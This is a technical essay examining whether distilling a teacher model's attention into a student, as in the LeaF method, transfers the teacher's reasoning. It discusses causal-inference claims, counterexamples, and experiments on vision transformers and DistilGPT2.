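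The same doubt applies to the result that motivated the method. Guo and colleagues took 12,000 mathematics problems the teacher had solved and kept those the student had failed. They then deleted the tokens picked out by the gradient comparison and retested the student without further training. Accuracy rose by more than 20% on the mathematics problems and by more than 10% in a similar experiment with code. On problems selected this way, the student starts at zero, so its accuracy cannot fall.

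Guo and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would have made the result easier to interpret. Deleting random spans of the same length from the same failed problems would show how often the student succeeds after any change of wording. They could also have deleted flagged spans from problems the student had solved, to show how often deletion makes the student fail.

The gain was larger on AMC and AIME competition problems than on the easier school problems of GSM8K. This counts against luck as the whole explanation, because a student that merely got a second try should succeed more often on easy problems. However, the AMC competitions are multiple choice, so lucky answers may be more common there if the dataset kept the options. The students' solutions also shared more words with the reference solutions after the deletions, but any change that produced more right answers would probably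 have the same effect.

Having found the spans, LeaF deletes them one at a time. If a problem contains two, "who owns a red bicycle" and "on a rainy Tuesday", the student trains on two altered copies that each lack one phrase. The alternative is a single copy that lacks both. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with these accuracies in percent:

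| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 42.8 |
| Standard distillation | 34.0 | 50.0 |
| All flagged spans deleted at once | 34.2 | 49.2 |
| One span deleted at a time | 37.4 | 54.4 |

Deleting all the flagged spans at once did almost nothing for the smaller student and slightly hurt the larger one. If the spans were simply sources of bias, this should have helped at least as much as deleting one. Guo and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that removing so much text makes the problems incoherent. Deleting one span at a time can also produce several altered copies of a problem instead of one, so some of its advantage may come from extra variety in the training text.

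### A loss without attention weights

In the second stage, the student trains on the original problem $X$ and on the problem without a flagged span, $X\setminus A$. If $y$ is the response, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's output probabilities, the loss is

$$L=\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(y|X)\,\|\,p_S(y|X)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(y|X\setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(y|X\setminus A)\big)$$

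The first term is ordinary distillation, and the second applies it to the shortened problem. Both compare output probabilities, so the loss is zero for any student that matches the teacher's probabilities on both versions, whatever its heads attend to. Arib and colleagues, by contrast, include a term that compares the student's attention weights with the teacher's.

LeaF therefore does not train the student to match the teacher's attention, as premise 2 requires. The match could still arise as a by-product. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one BiLSTM model only to reproduce another's predictions, the two ended up with similar attention. But those models had the same design, whereas LeaF's Llama teacher has at least 20 times as many parameters as its students.

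The loss does give a reason to expect something else of value, which is that the student will depend less on the deleted spans. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between two sets of output probabilities. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(S_X,S_{X\setminus A})\le d(S_X,T_X)+d(T_X,T_{X\setminus A})+d(T_{X\setminus A},S_{X\setminus A})$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the version of the problem in the subscript. The left side is how much the student's prediction changes when the span disappears. On the right, the middle distance is the teacher's own change, and training with LeaF shrinks the other two. Standard distillation trains only on the original problem, so it shrinks only the first directly.

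Pinsker's inequality bounds $d$ by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. If training reduces both divergences to 0.02, the first and last distances are at most 0.1 each. If the deletion then changes the teacher's probabilities by 0.05, it can change the student's by at most 0.25. This guarantee is loose and covers only the problems and spans in the training data. It is still the best argument for LeaF, and it doesn't involve attention.

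Guo and colleagues say that the loss works by contrasting the teacher's outputs before and after the deletion. It contains no such contrast, only two separate comparisons between teacher and student. Li and colleagues do include one. For each model $M$, they compute the change $\Delta_M$ in its output probabilities when they replace the tokens that matter most to the teacher, and they penalise the difference between the two models' changes:

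$$\ell_{\text{effect}}=\tfrac14\,\|\Delta_T-\Delta_S\|_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, and the factor of a quarter keeps the result between 0 and 1. This term trains the student to respond to a missing piece of evidence as the teacher does. The LeaF loss would also achieve this if it reached zero, but when it is above zero, the student's errors on the two versions of a problem can combine to make its response to the deletion quite different from the teacher's.

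### Confounding and adjustment

LeaF takes its causal vocabulary from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose review *Causal Inference* (2010) explains how to infer the effects of interventions from data combined with assumptions. A confounder is typically a common cause of two things whose relationship someone wants to understand. For instance, age affects both whether people take a heart drug and whether they have a heart attack. Simply comparing people who take the drug with people who don't would mix the drug's effect with that of age.

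Researchers use the term "confounder" in different ways. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) calls its meanings "diverse and vague" and offers formal definitions. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) compares several proposals, including Pearl's description of a confounder as a variable that belongs to every set of variables sufficient to remove the bias. In all the definitions it sets out, a confounder precedes the supposed cause, as age precedes the decision to take a drug.

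In the causal graph for LeaF, the confounder $A$ is a group of tokens in the prompt, with arrows to the rest of the prompt and to the output $Y$. The first arrow is hard to justify. In a finished problem, the words "red bicycle" do not cause the words "12 pens", because the writer chose both. The first arrow makes more sense in a second version of LeaF, which also deletes misleading passages from earlier parts of a response, because a mistaken early step can affect both later steps and the final answer.

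A different problem is that the arrow from $A$ to the output is real by the ordinary test of an intervention. LeaF selects a span because deleting it changes the student's answer, so the output depends on the span. Yet Guo and colleagues say in their conference slides that the method removes "the spurious edge from A to Y" and restores the true causal dependency.

Calling the relevant tokens the "true" causes confuses the facts that determine the right answer with the tokens that determine the student's answer. A red bicycle has no bearing on the price of pens, so a good student should ignore it. But if a particular student doesn't ignore it, a faithful explanation of that student's mistake has to include the bicycle. An attention heatmap that highlighted only the relevant numbers would look sensible but would be wrong about how the student reached its answer.

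Genuine confounding could still occur in the training data. Suppose that problems about sharing often contain the word "each" and often require division. The topic is then a common cause of the word and the operation, and a student might learn to divide whenever it sees "each". This fits Guo and colleagues' suggestion that distraction comes from spurious correlations in the training data. To support it, they would have to show that the flagged tokens tend to appear with particular answers or operations across many problems. LeaF examines each problem separately, so it cannot detect such a pattern.

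The paper's first equation does not describe confounding either. It splits the probability of an output, given that some token has the value $x$, into cases according to the value $a$ of the suspect tokens $A$:

$$P(Y\mid x)=\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,P(Y\mid x,a)$$

Guo and colleagues say that the probability takes this form when $A$ influences both the input and the output. In fact it takes this form for any $A$ at all, because the equation is just the rule for averaging over cases. To estimate what would happen if someone set the token to $x$, which Pearl writes as $do(x)$, one has to change the weights. The adjustment formula, as Pearl (2014) gives it, becomes in this notation

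$$P(Y\mid do(x))=\sum_a P(a)\,P(Y\mid x,a)$$

The weight $P(a)$ is how common each value of $A$ is across all texts, not only those that contain $x$. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, 2010) gives the exact conditions under which this kind of formula is valid. In the usual case, $A$ must account for all the confounding and must not be an effect of the token that someone sets.

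In an invented example, half of all problems contain a distracting phrase, but 90% of problems with the word "each" do. When "each" is present, the student solves 80% of the problems without the phrase and 40% of those with it. Ordinary conditioning gives an accuracy of $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.4=0.44$ for problems with "each". Adjustment gives $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.60$. Under the assumptions above, this is the accuracy one would see after putting "each" into problems regardless of what else they contain.

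LeaF calculates neither sum and does not need to. Researchers use adjustment when they cannot carry out the intervention, as when they have only medical records. With a language model, they can edit the prompt and run the model again. If the phrase alone explains the difference, deleting it from all the problems with "each" would give an accuracy of about 0.80, and researchers could interpret that figure without a causal graph.

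The deletion supports the clear but narrow causal claim that, with the rest of this problem unchanged, this student's answer before training depended on whether the span was there. It does not show how the span had its effect. Deletion moves every later token to a new position and can leave a broken sentence, and either might change the answer. Li and colleagues try to avoid this by replacing tokens with others that play a similar role in a different example. In their experiments, less careful replacements lowered the student's average score on four benchmarks from 66.34 to 63.85. Even a perfect replacement would not show that the span had acted through attention. Showing that would require blocking particular heads from attending to the span.

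### Results and controls

LeaF produces better student models than standard distillation. Guo and colleagues tested three students on GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench, which range from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. The table shows their average accuracy in percent.

| Student | Before training | Standard distillation | LeaF, deletions in problems only | LeaF, deletions in problems and responses | Gain of the last over standard |
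|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.96 | 33.03 | 34.40 | 34.71 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.29 | 50.29 | 51.88 | 53.21 | 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 42.85 | 60.38 | 62.03 | 62.54 | 2.16 |

The mean of the three gains is 2.25 points. The paper gives 2.41, which one can reproduce by taking the better version of LeaF separately for each student and test. Some of the differences involve few problems. On OlympiadBench, the full method raised the smallest student's score from 8.90% to 9.94%, or 7 more correct answers out of 674. The results include no measure of how much scores vary between training runs, but LeaF has higher average scores for all three students and on coding tasks too.

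These gains might have come from training on altered text of any kind, so Guo and colleagues tried other ways of choosing which tokens to remove from the training problems. Removing the same number of tokens at random lowered scores on GSM8K and OlympiadBench compared with standard distillation and raised them slightly on MATH. Removing the tokens with the highest perplexity, those hardest for a model to predict, brought modest gains on GSM8K and MATH but did about as well as random removal on OlympiadBench. Choosing tokens by gradient gave the best results on all three tests.

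The choice of tokens therefore matters, and extra copies of hard problems cannot be the whole explanation. However, the random control may have been at a disadvantage. Tokens chosen individually at random are likely to be scattered through a problem, while LeaF removes one continuous span. The collective deletions had already shown that removing too much text can cancel the benefit. Guo and colleagues mention applying their filter to the perplexity control but not to the random one. Without it, random deletion would sometimes remove facts needed for the answer.

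A fairer control would delete random continuous spans and keep only the deletions after which both models answer correctly. If a student trained on those did as well as one trained with LeaF, the benefit would come from the deletion test, and the comparison with the teacher's gradients would add nothing.

The best threshold was higher for the one-billion-parameter student (0.10 for deletions in problems) than for the three-billion-parameter one (0.05). Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models are more easily distracted. But a higher threshold also flags more tokens, which can change the number and length of the deleted spans, so the smaller student may have benefited from more varied training text.

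### The heatmap and a better test

The main evidence for the claim that LeaF makes a student more interpretable is one heatmap, for a problem that requires all the roots of a polynomial to be real numbers. The three-billion-parameter student trained with LeaF attended more to "real number", "all" and "are real" than the student trained with standard distillation. The LeaF student found that −1 is a root and then worked out when the remaining quadratic factor has real roots. The other student applied an inequality about averages that holds only for non-negative numbers, although some of the numbers it used might have been negative, and got the wrong answer. The slides by Guo and colleagues show a different problem, in which the LeaF student attended more to "multiple" and "5".

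The heatmap compares two students' attention without showing the teacher's beside it, so it cannot show that LeaF made the student's attention match the teacher's. The caption doesn't say which heads or layers the scores come from, and one or two selected problems cannot show how often the pattern occurs. The student may also have attended to "are real" without using it. A simple test would be to change the problem to require only one real root and check whether the student's method changed accordingly.

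The better defence of LeaF is that its students have become less sensitive to distraction, as the triangle inequality suggests they should. Researchers could test this by removing text from problems that the student has not trained on. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on their own method. They gave teacher and student new prompts, replaced the tokens that mattered most to the teacher, and measured how strongly each model's output responded. Across prompts, the correlation between the teacher's and the student's responses was 0.39 before training, 0.45 after standard distillation and 0.68 after their method.

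Matching outputs on intact prompts had thus done little to pass on the teacher's pattern of dependence, and training on the interventions did much more. The test used the same kind of replacement as the training, so it doesn't show that the resemblance extends to other changes. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues chose the training tokens by the teacher's attention instead of its gradients. The student averaged 64.59 on four benchmarks, compared with 62.26 for randomly chosen tokens and 66.34 for gradients, so the teacher's attention was a better guide to which tokens mattered than random choice, but a worse one than gradients.

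A similar test of LeaF would need carefully chosen spans. If researchers picked spans whose deletion had corrected the standard student's answers, the selection itself would make that student look easily distracted. They could instead insert irrelevant sentences into new problems and measure how much each student's answers change. They should also change numbers that the answer depends on and check that the LeaF student responds to those as strongly as before, because a student that ignored every change to the problem would also seem resistant to distraction.

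## Whether equal attention means equal computation

Suppose training achieved everything premise 2 requires, and the student's attention weights equalled the teacher's on every text. Under premise 3, the student would then depend on the same tokens in the same way. This premise is false because two models can have the same attention weights and outputs while relying on different tokens, even with a single head attending to two tokens.

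### A two-token counterexample

Let teacher and student each have one head, which gives token $a$ a weight of 0.9 and token $b$ a weight of 0.1. The teacher's values for the two tokens are 1 and 0.5, and the student's are 0 and 9.5. The outputs are

$$o_T=0.9\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.95,\qquad o_S=0.9\times0+0.1\times9.5=0.95$$

The heatmaps are identical and so are the answers. One can find out which token each answer depends on by setting a value to zero, keeping the attention weights fixed and recomputing the output.

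| Intervention | Teacher's output | Student's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Value of $a$ set to zero | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Value of $b$ set to zero | 0.90 | 0 |

Nearly all of the teacher's output comes from $a$, and all of the student's comes from $b$. The heatmap shows the relative contributions of $a$ and $b$ fairly well for the teacher, but reverses them for the student.

If two models give a token the same attention weight, the head's output responds equally in both to a change in that token's value. Here, if the value at $a$ rises by 1, the output rises by 0.9 in both models. But the weight doesn't measure how each model computes the value from the token. The student maps $a$ to zero, so $a$ contributes nothing to the head's output despite its large weight.

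An attention head computes its values separately from its attention weights, so within one layer any values can occur with any weights. In a deep model, however, the values in early layers affect the queries and keys in later layers, so equal attention in every layer would restrict the values somewhat.

The result also depends on the intervention. If $a$ is deleted from the text instead of having its value zeroed, $b$ receives all the weight. The teacher's output then falls to 0.5, while the student's rises to 9.5. By this test the student depends heavily on $a$, but only because $a$ acts as an attention sink, taking weight that would otherwise go to $b$.

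### How far more matching narrows the freedom

The natural reply is that the student could not keep this up over many texts. If a second text leads both models to weight the two tokens equally, the teacher's output is 0.75 and the student's is 4.75, and any loss on the outputs would penalise the difference. When each token has a fixed value, two texts with different weights are enough to settle both values:

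$$0.9v_a+0.1v_b=0.95,\qquad 0.5v_a+0.5v_b=0.75$$

The only solution is $v_a=1$ and $v_b=0.5$, the teacher's values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 independent equations for each entry of the value vectors, a small number by the standards of language-model training. The reply is therefore good for a one-layer model.

The argument is weaker for a deep model. The value at each position depends on the surrounding text, so each new text adds unknowns as well as equations. The output loss also compares final probabilities, not the output of each head, so other heads and later layers can compensate for a difference in one head. Even many texts cannot separate the effects of $a$ and $b$ if the two always occur together with the same weights, as the words of a fixed phrase might. The student may then rely on either one until a text contains $a$ without $b$.

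Matching the values as well rules out more differences. Two heads with equal weights and equal value vectors give equal outputs and respond identically when any value is set to zero. Even the partial comparison in MiniLM would distinguish the student above from its teacher, since the product of $b$'s value with itself is 0.25 in the teacher and 90.25 in the student. *Circuit Distillation* aligns the outputs of heads, which come one step later in the computation. But each quantity added to the loss constrains only one more step. Two heads can agree in all these respects even if the earlier layers of the two models filled the value vectors from different words, or if the later layers use the heads' outputs differently.

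The reply also assumes that training can produce the agreement it requires. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained image classifiers to reproduce the predictions of a teacher with the same design, so a perfect match was possible. With only light changes to the training images, such as crops and flips, the student agreed with the teacher almost perfectly on the images it trained on. Adding 50,000 synthetic images lowered that agreement to 95%, and a heavy mixture of rotations, flips and colour changes lowered it to 60%.

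Agreement on new images improved only slightly with more varied training data. With a teacher made of five networks, the best way of altering the images gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for plain crops and flips. Stanton and colleagues conclude that although more varied data make it easier in principle to identify the right student, they make that student harder to train in practice. Their networks had no attention heads, and adding an attention loss might make training easier, but more inputs alone do not guarantee a close match.

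### Vision transformers with another model's attention

Researchers have tested premise 3 to some extent in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They transfer a teacher's attention to a student that learns everything else from scratch. The experiments measure how accurately the models classify images and how well that accuracy holds up on a different kind of image. They don't measure reasoning, but premise 3 is a general claim about what attention determines, so a failure here would count against it.

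The starting point is a result by Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. Their main teacher had learned to fill in the hidden patches of images and had never learned to classify them. In the method they call Attention Copy, the student runs beside the teacher and uses the teacher's attention weights in every head, but learns its values, feed-forward networks and final layer from a random start. Attention Distillation is ordinary attention matching, so the student computes its own attention. They compared both with a network trained from scratch and with fine-tuning, which starts from all of the teacher's weights. The accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, were:

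| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0 |
| Attention Copy | 85.1 |
| Attention Distillation | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.7 |

Copying attention from an untrained network lowered accuracy to 72.7%, so the gain from copying the teacher's attention did not come merely from having a fixed pattern to follow. The differences between heads also mattered. When the researchers averaged the teacher's attention over the heads in each layer before copying it, accuracy was 82.2%, slightly worse than training from scratch.

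The more important finding for premise 3 is that the students that received attention computed different features from the fine-tuned model, features being the vectors that a model computes inside its layers. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of features with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and changes of scale. The students' features were about as unlike the fine-tuned model's as those of a network trained from scratch. The models also made partly different mistakes, since averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned model raised accuracy to 86.3%. Models with attention from the same source therefore reached the same accuracy using different features.

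This comparison does not quite fit premise 3, because the two models did not have equal attention throughout. Fine-tuning had changed the later layers' attention, and the distilled student matched only the first 18 of the teacher's 24 layers. CKA can also miss some forms of shared information. A cleaner test would compare the fine-tuned model with a student that copies that model's attention. Such a student reached 85.6% accuracy, almost the same as the fine-tuned model, but similar accuracy doesn't show whether the two models computed their answers in the same way.

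Li and colleagues also found that a student whose attention is more like the teacher's does not always perform better. A student that copied only the teacher's queries and learned its own keys reached 85.6%, which is better than copying the attention weights themselves. A student that copied only the keys reached 84.4%, although its attention resembled the teacher's more closely than the query-copying student's did. Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons, because different attention patterns can produce the same layer output. For example, two heads can average a whole image by taking the top and bottom halves or the left and right halves. Equal attention is therefore not necessary for equal computation either.

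The distilled and fine-tuned models both scored 85.7% on ordinary test images, but the fine-tuned model did better on unusual ones. On photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong, it scored 56.5% and the distilled model 54.3%. On art, cartoons and other renditions, the scores were 59.6% and 56.8%. The fine-tuned model also did better on sketches and on a new set of ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the teacher's features, which the distilled model never received, help when test images differ from the training images.

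### Teachers whose attention does not help

*Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two methods with 20 teachers from 11 model families. Attention from seven families helped students, by as much as 13.9 percentage points. Attention from the other four, including the widely used CLIP and DINOv2, made students perform worse than those trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 points. Training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 20 didn't remove the deficit.

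The four failing families had parts that the standard student lacked. DINOv2, for example, has learned factors called LayerScale, which rescale what each block adds to the running vector, and CLIP has an extra normalisation step. Qin and colleagues added the missing parts to the student with random starting values. With a small DINOv2 teacher, Attention Copy went from 3.2 points below the corresponding student without transfer to 13.7 points above it. A student with the extra parts, trained from scratch, did 3 points worse than the standard student, so the parts did not help by themselves.

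The fourth failing family, BEiTv2, needed both LayerScale and a term that adjusts attention according to the distance between patches. With Attention Copy, the standard student was 4.5 points below its baseline. It was 2.1 points below with LayerScale alone, 1.3 points below with the distance term alone, and 17.9 points above with both. How much the student gained from the teacher's attention therefore depended on the rest of the student's architecture.

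The distilled students that failed did not match their teachers' attention in every layer, so their failures don't show that identical attention can accompany different computation. With DINOv2 as the teacher, the standard student matched the first nine layers almost exactly, with a KL divergence below 0.01, but in the last three layers the divergence was between 1.3 and 2.7. Premise 2 therefore failed in the layers nearest the output. Students with the added parts stayed close to their teachers in every layer.

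The copied students might be cleaner cases, but Qin and colleagues describe the copying in two ways. In one, the student takes over the teacher's attention matrices and keeps them frozen. A student with its own features would feed different vectors into those matrices and so get different attention weights. In the other, the student's attention equals the teacher's by construction. If the second description is correct, these students had exactly the attention of an excellent model and still did worse than students that had to learn their own.

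A further experiment shows how much of what helps a student lies outside the teacher's attention blocks. The researchers initialized students with only a teacher's attention blocks or only its feed-forward networks, then trained the whole model. With DINOv2, the attention blocks lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.7%, while the feed-forward networks raised it to 69.2%. Even with DeiT, whose attention transfers well, the feed-forward networks raised accuracy by 11.7 points and the attention blocks by 5.7.

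Qin and colleagues also checked whether the helpful teachers had better heatmaps, by scoring how well each model's final-layer attention located the labelled object. DeiT's attention helped and DINOv2's did not, although DeiT scored 51.6 and DINOv2 69.8. Adding the missing parts to the BEiTv2 student turned its loss in performance into a gain but lowered its localisation score from 68.2 to 51.6. In these models, better localisation did not predict whether a student could use the attention, even though a heatmap focused on the object is more plausible as an explanation.

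### A nearly exact copy

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, measured how closely the students copied their teacher's attention. The models were small vision transformers that sorted images into 100 classes, and their teacher had again learned by filling in hidden patches. After training, the distilled students' attention was on average 0.017 nats from the teacher's. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the first section are about 0.27 nats from equal weights.) The fine-tuned models, which started with the teacher's own attention, ended 1.65 nats away, and models trained from scratch ended 2.15 nats away. The distance did not exceed 0.042 nats in any layer of any distilled student, so premise 2 held very closely.

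Ponnock then compared robustness, defined as accuracy on four sets of unusual images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.491 and 0.496. The distilled students scored between 0.437 and 0.478 when a standard rule stopped their training because accuracy on ordinary images had levelled off. Before any training, Ponnock had set 0.01 as the smallest gap that would count, and the gap was larger than that in all three pairs of models.

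The rule had stopped the three students at very different times, however. Ponnock retrained each from the same random seed for the full 300 epochs:

| Seed | Epoch at which training stopped | Robustness gap at that point | Gap after 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 145 | 0.0575 | 0.0044 |
| Second | 220 | 0.0323 | 0.0013 |
| Third | 290 | 0.0181 | 0.0110 |

With full training, the gap fell below the threshold for two of the three seeds and stayed just above it for the third. Most of the original gap came from stopping training too early, because robustness kept rising after accuracy had nearly levelled off. The gap between Ponnock's models is therefore poor evidence that students with copied attention must end up less robust. Li and colleagues trained larger models for a fixed time, and longer training might narrow their gap too.

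A gap remains by some measures. After full training, the fine-tuned models kept 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points more of their accuracy on the photographs chosen to defeat classifiers, while the distilled students did better on renditions such as art and cartoons. On images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, the one fine-tuned model tested scored 0.755 and the fully trained students about 0.71. Some researchers define robustness as how far a model's accuracy on unusual images exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. By that measure, when the first two students' training stopped, they were already more robust than the fine-tuned models, and robustness tended to fall with longer training.

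Comparing earlier and later versions of one student is a better test of whether equal attention means equal computation than comparing the students with the fine-tuned models. The second comparison cannot answer the question because the two groups attend quite differently. In the first student, a summary measure of the attention pattern reached its final value by epoch 24 and barely changed afterwards. The version selected by the stopping rule had an accuracy of 82.5% and a robustness of 0.437. After full training, the student had almost the same attention, but its accuracy was 88.5% and its robustness was 0.490. What the model computed from its attention therefore kept changing for most of the training, even though the attention had settled early.

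To test whether attention affects robustness, Ponnock trained more students with a penalty that makes the positions in a head attend to different places. The strongest penalty lowered the overlap between positions by 0.025. This is about half the difference between the distilled and fine-tuned models, but the change was in the direction away from the fine-tuned models. At every penalty strength, robustness differed on average by less than one percentage point from that of unpenalised students with equal accuracy, with no consistent trend.

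This null result is limited evidence because the penalty changed one feature of the attention pattern and little else. Even at the strongest penalty, the students' attention stayed 0.0135 nats from the teacher's, as close as without the penalty. With three seeds for each strength, the statistical uncertainty ranged from ±2.6 to ±7.7 points, so an effect of a few points could have gone undetected. Ponnock says the results are consistent with robustness depending on features but do not prove it. A stronger test would give students attention that differs substantially from the teacher's and check whether their features could compensate.

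### Students trained on outputs alone

A student trained only to give its teacher's answers often fails to match them. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues trained a small image classifier on the outputs of a network with the same architecture. The two agreed on only 77% of test images, although their features were similar, with CKA scores from 0.89 to 0.94. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement between a student and its teacher may therefore come from both being good at the task, not from anything particular to that teacher.

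Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, examined the internals of a 12-layer teacher, GPT-2 small, and a 6-layer student, DistilGPT2, which learned from GPT-2's output probabilities and ordinary next-word prediction. In their main task, a model reads a text that begins, for example, "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." and has to supply the next number in the sequence. They measured success by how far the model's score for the correct number exceeds its score for the last number in the text. This margin was 6.11 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average over scrambled texts, which removes the head's information about the sequence.

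| Role of the head | Teacher's margin lost | Student's margin lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | 28% | No such head found |
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves the numbers to the last position | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the next number | 35% | 78% |

One of the teacher's heads had no counterpart in the student, and the student relied more heavily on the other three. The percentages exaggerate this difference because the student's score was lower to begin with. In absolute terms, removing the head that moves the numbers lowered the teacher's score by about 2.5 and the student's by about 2.7, which is nearly the same. Removing the head that detects the numbers lowered the scores by about 2.0 and 3.3, so the student did depend more on that head.

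Some functions also merged, but in the feed-forward networks rather than the heads. One network in the student appeared to perform the functions of two in the teacher that together compute the next number. Its main patterns of activity resembled those of both (similarities of 0.63 and 0.69), and the correct number emerged at the corresponding depth. This evidence is suggestive, but replacing the teacher's two networks with the student's one would be a stronger test.

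The head that finds the next number is the closest example in a real language model to the two-token counterexample. In both models, this head attends from the last position to the last number in the text, with a weight of 0.55 in the teacher and 0.71 in the student, so the two heads would look alike on a heatmap. Haskins and Adams translated each head's output into scores for words. The correct next number was among the top five words in 87% of texts for the teacher's head and 97% for the student's. The number already in the text, which the head attends to, was among the top five in 59% of texts for the teacher's head but under 4% for the student's. The teacher's head often promotes both the old number and its successor, while the student's promotes almost only the successor.

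A change in attention cannot explain this difference, because the student's head gives the old number more weight. However, nobody had trained this student to match attention, and the attention weights were only similar. The example shows that similar attention can accompany different outputs in a language model, but not how often this happens after attention matching.

Students in other model pairs also relied more heavily on single components than their teachers did. On the number task, removing one component reduced GPT-2's margin by an average of 3.1% and DistilGPT2's by 12.2%. The figures were 6.3% and 16.9% for BERT and its student DistilBERT, and 0.8% and 2.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a student half that size. Some increase is expected because the students have half as many layers to do the same work, but the average reduction more than doubled in all three pairs.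 The Llama student was also made by removing layers from its teacher before distillation, so any resemblance between the two may be inherited rather than learned through distillation.

Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score for comparing models without examining each head by hand. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component, then multiplies their similarity by how closely they agree in importance to the task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 score 0.95 on the number task. They still score 0.94 when number words replace the digits, although the student then favors the wrong answer by 1.6 while the teacher favors the right one by 3.8. The score does distinguish between models somewhat, since GPT-2 and the unrelated DistilBERT get 0.77 on the number task, but a high score evidently doesn't mean that the student can carry out the teacher's computation.

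The sentences about Mary and John, which earlier researchers used to trace GPT-2's heads, give a similar result. DistilGPT2 has a head that attends from each word to the one before it, in a pattern almost identical to the teacher's. It also has a head that attends to the correct name, though more weakly than the teacher's does. Yet DistilGPT2 scores the wrong name slightly higher than the right one, by 0.29, while GPT-2 scores the right name higher by 3.26.

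## Whether a better student shows that the attention carried reasons

The usual evidence for premise 3 is indirect. A student scores higher after training on its teacher's attention, and researchers infer that the attention conveyed why the teacher's answers are right. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the same kind of argument about gradients in *AD-KD*. They object that students usually imitate a teacher's behaviour but not the reasoning behind it, so they transfer to the student gradient-based scores for how much each token contributed to the teacher's decisions. Their evidence is better results on a standard language-understanding benchmark.

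A student can score higher without having learned the teacher's reasons. An extra loss term may keep it from overfitting, make training easier or give it information about the answers.

### Explanations that help a student predict its teacher

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turned the inference into a careful test, which they illustrate with a university admissions committee. An applicant can learn to predict the committee's decisions to some extent by studying past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also explained each decision informatively, the applicant should predict new ones better.

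In their main experiments, both parties are language models. The teacher, a BERT model, classifies film reviews and is right 93.5% of the time. The researchers measure simulation accuracy, which is the share of new reviews $x$ on which the student $f_S$ gives the same verdict as the teacher $f_T$:

$$A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\big]$$

An explanation method is scored by how much this figure rises when the student trains with its explanations. The student never sees explanations for the test reviews, because an explanation can reveal the verdict. A method could, for example, highlight the opening words of every positive review and the words just after them in every negative one. A student that saw these highlights at test time could read off each verdict without learning anything about the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues included this highlighting scheme as a control,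 along with random highlights.

Each method highlighted 10% of the tokens. One method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Some students had an extra loss that pulled their attention towards the highlighted tokens, which is a crude form of attention matching. Others were also trained to predict which tokens the method had highlighted. The table shows simulation accuracy in percent.

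| Highlights in training | BERT, attention loss, 2,000 reviews | BERT, second task, 8,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, second task, 4,000 reviews | Same BiLSTM, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 92.4 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Code for the verdict | 88.3 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Size of gradient | 92.4 | 94.2 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
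| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention helped the BERT students most, even when they learned from it through the second task. With 2,000 reviews, students taught with attention scored 2.8 points higher than students taught with random highlights, so the choice of words mattered.

The BiLSTM results are a reason for caution about what a gain implies. With 4,000 reviews, the teacher's attention raised this student's score by 7.0 points, even though the student has no attention weights and so cannot have learned to attend as the teacher does. Random highlights raised it by 4.7 points, and the code by 6.3. Pruthi and colleagues do not mark those two gains as statistically significant, and both were much smaller with 8,000 reviews. Still, a researcher whose only control was "no highlights" would have credited attention with all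 7.0 points.

Attention may also help because it marks words that matter to the task, whether or not the teacher relied on them. In another experiment, people had marked the passages that supported their own verdicts. These passages didn't describe any model's computation, but training on them with the attention loss raised a BERT student's accuracy at predicting the verdicts from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews.

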